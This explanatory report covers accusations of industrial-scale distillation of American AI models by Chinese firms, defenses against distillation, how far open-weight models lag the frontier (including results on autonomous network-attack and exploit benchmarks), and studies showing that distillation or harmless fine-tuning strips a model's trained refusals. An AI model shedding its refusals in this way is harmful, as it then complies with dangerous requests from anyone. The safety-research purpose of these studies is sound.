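In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and Claude's response. In a June letter to US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which reports that Reuters saw the letter. In September, Anthropic published much higher figures.

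| Disclosure | Accused company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before 23 February |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | before 23 February |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | before 23 February |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |

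The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they cannot be added. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second about 1.6 million, so either the activity grew or Anthropic got better at finding it.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The requests concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning.

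An exchange doesn't always yield a separate training example, because an agent sends a new request at every step and one programming task can account for dozens of exchanges. Anthropic also reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its own training systems, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their customers' requests without telling those customers. Even so, the volume is more than enough for distillation. If Alibaba kept only 1 percent of the 151 million exchanges, it would have about 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train the six models it distilled from R1.

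Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these numbers. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization, calls them "provider-reported allegations" in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges combines the February and June announcements but omits the larger September figures. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. But Google and OpenAI also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' output in coordinated campaigns, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

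### The US government's advisory

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI endorsed the accusation and extended it. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than merely a supplement to it.

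The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. It lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out later:

| Listed model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
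| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The original R1 cannot have learned from a model that did not exist yet. The agencies may mean later versions, because DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 and V3.2. That would explain the list, but the agencies do not say so, and the last three models in the table also came out after the advisory's period ended in mid-2025. The list is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's later models than about the original R1 of January 2025. It includes no reasoning model that was available before R1, not even OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate.

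The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use and modify, so not every entry points to a breach of a developer's terms. The most serious entry is Claude Fable 5, from which the agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data to train Kimi K3.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The figure covered only the chip time for V3's final training run, not the full cost of developing the model. But including the price of the teacher's text would probably not have raised it much, since even the $160,000 estimated earlier for 800,000 traces from an expensive teacher is only about 3 percent of $5.6 million. Distillation saves much more by avoiding the cost of developing the teacher, which someone else paid.

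### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its findings, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) on 17 November, describe how distillation spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans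 for coordinating several agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it let developers get repeated use out of one expensive query.

This evidence is easier to check than Anthropic's because the researchers published it themselves, but it shows less. It involves a few thousand answers in a research paper, not millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts, and researchers elsewhere do similar work, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but they contain no instruction for companies to distill American models.

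### The replies

The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published its article. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek disputed earlier allegations in 2025. Its researchers told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text.

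China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if it acts against Chinese companies. The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

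Most of this reply defends distillation in general, which Anthropic and the US agencies both call a legitimate technique. American companies that distill Chinese open-weight models are using models that the developers published for others to build on. The ministry's general denial doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. However, a US official told Reuters that when the US raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

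The charge of double standards is stronger when it concerns training data in general. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). The settlement weakens Anthropic's standing to complain, but it doesn't affect whether the accusations are true.

### How much distillation explains

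Even if every count is right, the counts don't measure how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's position is between these two. It wrote that the advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

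The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows only that the companies valued the data, not what it contributed. Anthropic has more direct evidence. It found in its own experiments that distillation can greatly improve programming, reasoning and the use of tools with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. DeepSeek's results also support this, since R1's 32B student did far better than the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. A large effect is therefore possible, but whether distillation had one on Qwen or Kimi depends on what else went into them.

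SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Reading approximate values from a chart, it puts the American lead at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

The timing of the first of these periods does not fit the "main reason" claim well. The lead had already shrunk to 3 points by January 2025, only a few months after the earliest campaigns in the advisory. It then grew during 2025, while more companies took up distillation. Washington's best reply is that "at least late 2024" is only the earliest date the agencies can document, and that developers could have trained on GPT-4's output well before then. The narrowing from 9 points to 5 fits the claim better, since Anthropic's largest counts date from 2026. But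 Chinese developers also improved their own methods in that period, and SCSP concludes that benchmark data alone cannot separate their progress from gains due to distillation.

Some of the progress cannot have come from training on a teacher model's outputs. Much of the low price of DeepSeek's models comes from shrinking the key-value cache and dividing the model into experts, and Claude's answers do not reveal how to do either. R1-Zero also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without a teacher's traces. In 2026 it is harder to separate independent progress from progress that relied on a closed model, because Alibaba allegedly used Claude for engineering work as well as for training data.

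There is also no single correct figure for distillation's share of a model's improvement. Developers usually use distillation first and reinforcement learning afterward, and each makes the other more effective. In an invented example, a base model scores 20 on a test, 30 after distillation alone, 35 after reinforcement learning alone and 60 after both. Distillation adds 10 of the 40 points if it is counted first, and 25 if it is counted last. The US official could therefore call distillation the main reason for the improvement, and a Chinese engineer could call it a minor one, even if they were describing the same model.

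Properly testing how much distillation helped would require training the same base model with and without the American models' output. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. The public evidence indicates that distillation probably helped recent Chinese models substantially, especially at programming and agentic tasks, but does not establish that it was the main cause of their gains.

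### Detecting distillation from usage

Providers try to prevent distillation by finding the accounts responsible, showing less of their models' reasoning, and changing the reasoning they show so that other models learn less from it.

The purpose of a single request is rarely clear. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations of that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much more suspicious. Anthropic trains classifiers to recognize such patterns and shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. The US agencies recommend the same kind of sharing, because a campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each one.

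Because distillers are a small share of customers, even an accurate detector can flag more legitimate accounts than distillers. If 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts will flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 ordinary customers. More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent, so the provider needs further evidence before it bans anyone. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. In this example, most of the people who got altered responses would be legitimate customers, and they would not know that the responses had been changed.

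Detection also comes late, so a ban stops further collection but the distiller keeps the text it already has. Uren doubts that the United States can defeat what he calls the distillation ecosystem.

### Summarized traces

The reasoning trace is especially valuable for distillation because the student model learns from every token in it. Many providers therefore show only a summary of the trace. The summary leaves out most of the intermediate steps, including the false starts and corrections from which a student could learn to recover from its own mistakes.

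*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary of a model's reasoning can also introduce false statements and obscure key steps, which makes the answer harder for users to trust. A summary also does not hide the final answer. A customer who asks for a computer program has to receive it, and a good program is useful training data even without the reasoning behind it.

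### Altered traces

Researchers have looked for a compromise in which users see a full trace that works poorly as training data. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, express the aim as two conditions:

accuracy of student trained on clean traces − accuracy of student trained on altered traces > δ

accuracy of teacher − accuracy of teacher with altered traces ≤ ε

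Here δ is large and ε is small, so the defense should harm the student model a lot while barely affecting paying customers.

Earlier methods met the first condition but made the teacher's traces harder to read. One such method, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher toward tokens that a stand-in student would learn less from. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* that it could leave the final answer correct while the trace switched languages or broke into meaningless fragments. Measuring only the teacher's accuracy would miss this damage. Visibly broken traces also reveal that a defense is in use. Dao and colleagues instead train a small add-on to the teacher that penalizes departures from its normal writing and lets the
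 strength of the defense be adjusted.

Hartman and colleagues edit the trace after the teacher finishes it. They delete a limited number of sentences that strongly influence the later reasoning, starting with plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks. These sentences contain few facts or calculations, so the trace stays readable and the final answer does not change.

Ma and colleagues use a second model to rewrite the whole trace. Their teacher was one of R1's distilled students, with 7 billion parameters, and the rewriter was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The most effective instruction told the rewriter to restate the reasoning in esoteric, formal and densely technical language. The researchers then trained small students on clean traces, on rewritten ones, or on the final answers alone. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,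 and on the harder MATH benchmark:

| Student and test | Clean traces | Rewritten traces | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

The Qwen student lost 61.3 points on GSM8K, while the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.6 percent because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's errors. The low scores of students trained on answers alone show how much students learn from the working. They also partly reflect that these students learn to respond without any working.

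Difficult vocabulary alone does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers asked the teacher to write in the same dense style from the start, students learned almost as well as they did from clean traces. The quality of the rewriter mattered more. When the 7B teacher rewrote its own traces, the Llama-3.2-3B student's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 30.2 percent instead of 8.6 percent.

A provider would have to pay to rewrite every trace, and it is unclear how users would feel about the result. Another AI model rated the rewritten traces only slightly less readable than the originals (3.73 against 3.96 out of 5), but the rewriting instruction asked for text that a non-specialist would find unclear, and the study did not test the traces on people. The experiments used small models and only the simplest form of distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's text. Javaheri, Panfilov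 and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that such defenses weaken once the student is trained further.

Rewriting can also help a provider prove that distillation took place. Ma and colleagues had the rewriter add a watermark, an arbitrary association between a code and a number, to a tenth of the traces. A student trained on the traces tends to supply the number when given the code. With 20 test questions, the method identified the three students they tested in 99 to 100 percent of trials, and it wrongly flagged models that had not seen the watermark in at most 2 percent. Such a watermark would show more convincingly than account records that a rival had trained on a provider's traces, but it could not show how much the rival's model had gained from them.

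## How far downloadable models trail the frontier

The Chinese developers accused of distilling American models publish the weights of many of their own models, so whatever brought those models closer to the frontier also brought downloadable AI closer to it. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a more accessible model matching it. Recent estimates range from about two months to about ten, depending mostly on which tests the researchers used.

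### Finding the date

To measure a lag, researchers score open-weight and closed models on the same scale, then find when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Raschka did this with the Progress Index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its lag at release was 64 days, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high.

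The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December it had reached 93 days. Estimates therefore depend on whether researchers measure the lag only on release days or average it over the whole period. If each new open-weight model is three months behind at release and a new one comes out every four months, the lag ranges from three to seven months and averages five.

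### Putting models on one scale

A single test is a poor ruler over several years, because it is too hard for the early models and too easy for the late ones. CAISI combines many tests using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

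p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the models' results. For V4 Pro, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p / (1 − p), as e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI converts capability to points, with 400 points for a tenfold difference in odds. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800:

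ratio of odds = 10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Fourteen times the odds does not mean fourteen times the chance:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.57 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14.1 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The two models look almost the same on easy tasks and very different on hard ones.

This version of the method assumes that the ratio is the same for every task, which is only roughly true. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning (74 percent to 79), but fell far behind on PortBench, a test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language (44 percent to 78). CAISI's overall score gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and different weights would produce a different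 lag.

### Overall estimates

CAISI found that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Epoch AI estimates a smaller gap. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points.

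The lag in months doesn't match the gap in points well. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Epoch AI's interval for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If Kimi's true score were at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 would have matched it eight months earlier. If it were at the top, Kimi would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest closed models on sale at the time. Some of this uncertainty probably shifts all the scores together, so the lag is less uncertain than the interval suggests, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means little.

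Mozilla reached a similar figure by another route, using METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time. The closed models' limit was 1.74 times as long as the open-weight models', and it was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time the closed models needed to grow by that factor:

lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that the open-weight models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close.

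### Hacking tests and what they cost

Cybersecurity has the most detailed comparisons, because governments run their own tests. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require deep expertise. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

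AISI also runs longer tests on simulated networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

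The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices in July, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4 Pro. V4 Pro's figure is so low because most of the tokens in an agent's run are cached input, for which DeepSeek charges very little. If all 100 million had been output tokens, the run would have cost $87.

A cheap run is less of a bargain if the model gets stuck halfway, so AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

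| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. This comparison somewhat favors the open-weight models because it leaves out every task on which they were unreliable. DeepSeek also raised its prices in August, so the price gap is probably smaller now.

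UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network has deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so a complete run shows that a model can attack a small, poorly protected company once it has a way in.

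The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24 percent. But Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, while the leading closed models averaged 20. An average score that includes partial credit can therefore make a model look closer to the frontier than it is at producing working attacks.

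Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October and found a slightly longer lag.

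### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates are below, in order of date:

| Source | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
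| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, overall | 6 months |

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models trail the frontier most in hacking. They appear to in Epoch AI's figures, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

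Much of the disagreement over the gap arises because developers could see some tests in advance but not others. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with a closed model eight months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list beforehand and included two tests DeepSeek could not have trained on, PortBench and a non-public set of abstract puzzles. V4 Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 on both, although DeepSeek's results suggested the two models were about equal.

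GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software repair tasks, close to the older Opus 4.6's 79 percent. The gap was wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Public mathematics tests no longer separate the models. On a mock AIME, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and the stronger Opus 4.8 scored 97.1.

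*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can produce such a difference without cheating because, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, they can easily raise a public score by training on many tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier's group selected, but the group still preferred Fable for daily work. Private tests may also cover different skills, but they are still the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work, and they point to a lag of more than half a year.

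CAISI allowed each model 1 million tokens per task on PortBench, weighting different kinds of token differently. Equal token budgets allow a fair comparison of models, but not necessarily of what users can get for a limited amount of money. AISI's run on Opus cost $85, which would have paid for about 71 runs on V4 Pro, though extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds. On short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks.

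Testers may also set up open-weight models in ways that lower their scores. AISI did not tune its setup for these models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, but CAISI used that prompt in its published results. It also followed the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of their scores, so poor setup is unlikely to explain most of an eight-month lag.

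For the hacking tests in the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and AISI switched off the filters around the closed American models, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Ordinary customers can't switch off those filters, so the gap between what the public can get from a closed model and from a downloaded one is smaller than the gap in ability.

All these estimates use release dates, but developers often have a model for months before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release, so it would have been 289 days behind what Anthropic had privately. Open-weight developers also hold finished models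 back for a while, which would reduce the difference. Release dates are the right choice for measuring how access widens, but they are less useful for measuring how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag is shrinking, and that measuring all models on a single scale hides this. Because each benchmark suits the models of its time, they divide the history into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the model that opened each one. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it after 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 opened the agent era, and Kimi K2.6 matched it after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the lag halves with each era.

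Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the researchers chose where each began. They note that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so measuring from that model instead of Opus 4.5 gives a much smaller drop in the lag, from 8.5 months to 6.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how much a trend can depend on the test. He fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which would reach zero around 3 December 2026. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the lag averaged just under five months and barely changed over the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company.

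Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't show a steady decline either:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo was the leading American open-weight model when it came out, so an organization that won't use Chinese models faces a lag about three months longer than one that will.

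AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its finding could not be used to predict how quickly open-weight models would repeat those jumps. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's lag at 6 to 7 months, which suggests that the gap has stopped narrowing, although Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

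If frontier progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in time stays constant. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That 8-point gain came in a little over two months and equals the average gap between open-weight and closed models in the first part of the year.

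### Models that fit on one graphics card

Most of the models in these comparisons need a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at models that could run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500. The best of them matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, from eight months earlier, scored 52, and o3-mini, from six months earlier, scored 55.

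Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from this that any frontier ability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The evidence for that is thinner than the evidence for larger models. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Its comparison also relied on exam questions, a composite index and users' ratings of chatbot answers, not on long tasks such as The Last Ones. Small models remember fewer facts, and mistakes accumulate over many steps, so models that run on a home computer are probably more than a year behind the frontier on long tasks.

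## What happens to safeguards when a model is distilled or released

Open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier in ability, but their safeguards are much further behind. One reason is that filters, monitoring and account bans run on the provider's servers, so they do not carry over when someone downloads a model or trains a student model on its answers.

By contrast, the developer trains refusals into the model's parameters, so they come with the download, at least at first. A student model trained by distillation learns to refuse only if its training data teach it to.

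### Why a student need not learn to refuse

If a student model's training data contain no harmful requests, they also contain no examples of the teacher refusing them. Data for teaching reasoning, such as the mathematics and code that made up most of the examples for R1's students, seldom include harmful requests. Checking for correct answers also removes stray refusals, since a refusal never matches the expected answer.

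Many student models already refuse some harmful requests before distillation because their developers trained them to. Further training can weaken these refusals even when all the new data are harmless, because it changes the parameters that produce refusals and nothing in the data penalizes the student for refusing less. A distilled model can therefore lack its teacher's refusals and also lose some of its own.

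### Harmful compliance before and after distillation

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied a medical model called Meditron-7B using only its answers. They sent it 48,000 ordinary medical questions and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 of the responses, at a cost of about $12. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. Then they sent harmful medical requests to both models and to the untrained Llama model, and a classifier judged the responses:

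| Model | Unsafe responses to 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe responses to 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 66% | 49% |
| Llama 3 before distillation | 46% | 48% |
| Llama 3 after distillation | 86% | 65% |

The student was less safe than its teacher, Meditron, and less safe than it had been before distillation. But Meditron was a poor example of a safe teacher, since the classifier flagged 66 percent of its responses to the handwritten requests. The paper also reports that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14 percent of those requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 66 percent flagged.

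It is also unclear how much of Meditron's skill the student picked up. After training, Llama's answers were less similar to Meditron's on one measure (0.42, down from 0.50) and slightly more similar on another. The experiment shows that cheap training on harmless answers can make a model much more compliant, but it is weaker evidence about models distilled from a teacher that refuses reliably.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with students that already refused most harmful requests. They trained three small models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, each with a larger model from the same family as its teacher. The students learned from reference answers and from the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how often, in percent, harmful requests from a test called HarmBench succeeded:

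| Student | Before training | Reference answers only | Distillation | Distillation without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

All three students complied more often after ordinary distillation. On another test, SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose from 16 to 51 percent. But in some cases training without a teacher raised compliance just as much, bringing Qwen's rate on HarmBench to 31.9 percent and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench to 53 percent. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from further training on data without refusals, whether or not a teacher wrote the answers.

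The last column shows results without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. In this case, the students kept more of their refusals but improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the format of the student's training text for the loss of refusals. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because compliance on HarmBench barely rose when the student's text had the markers and the teacher's did not.

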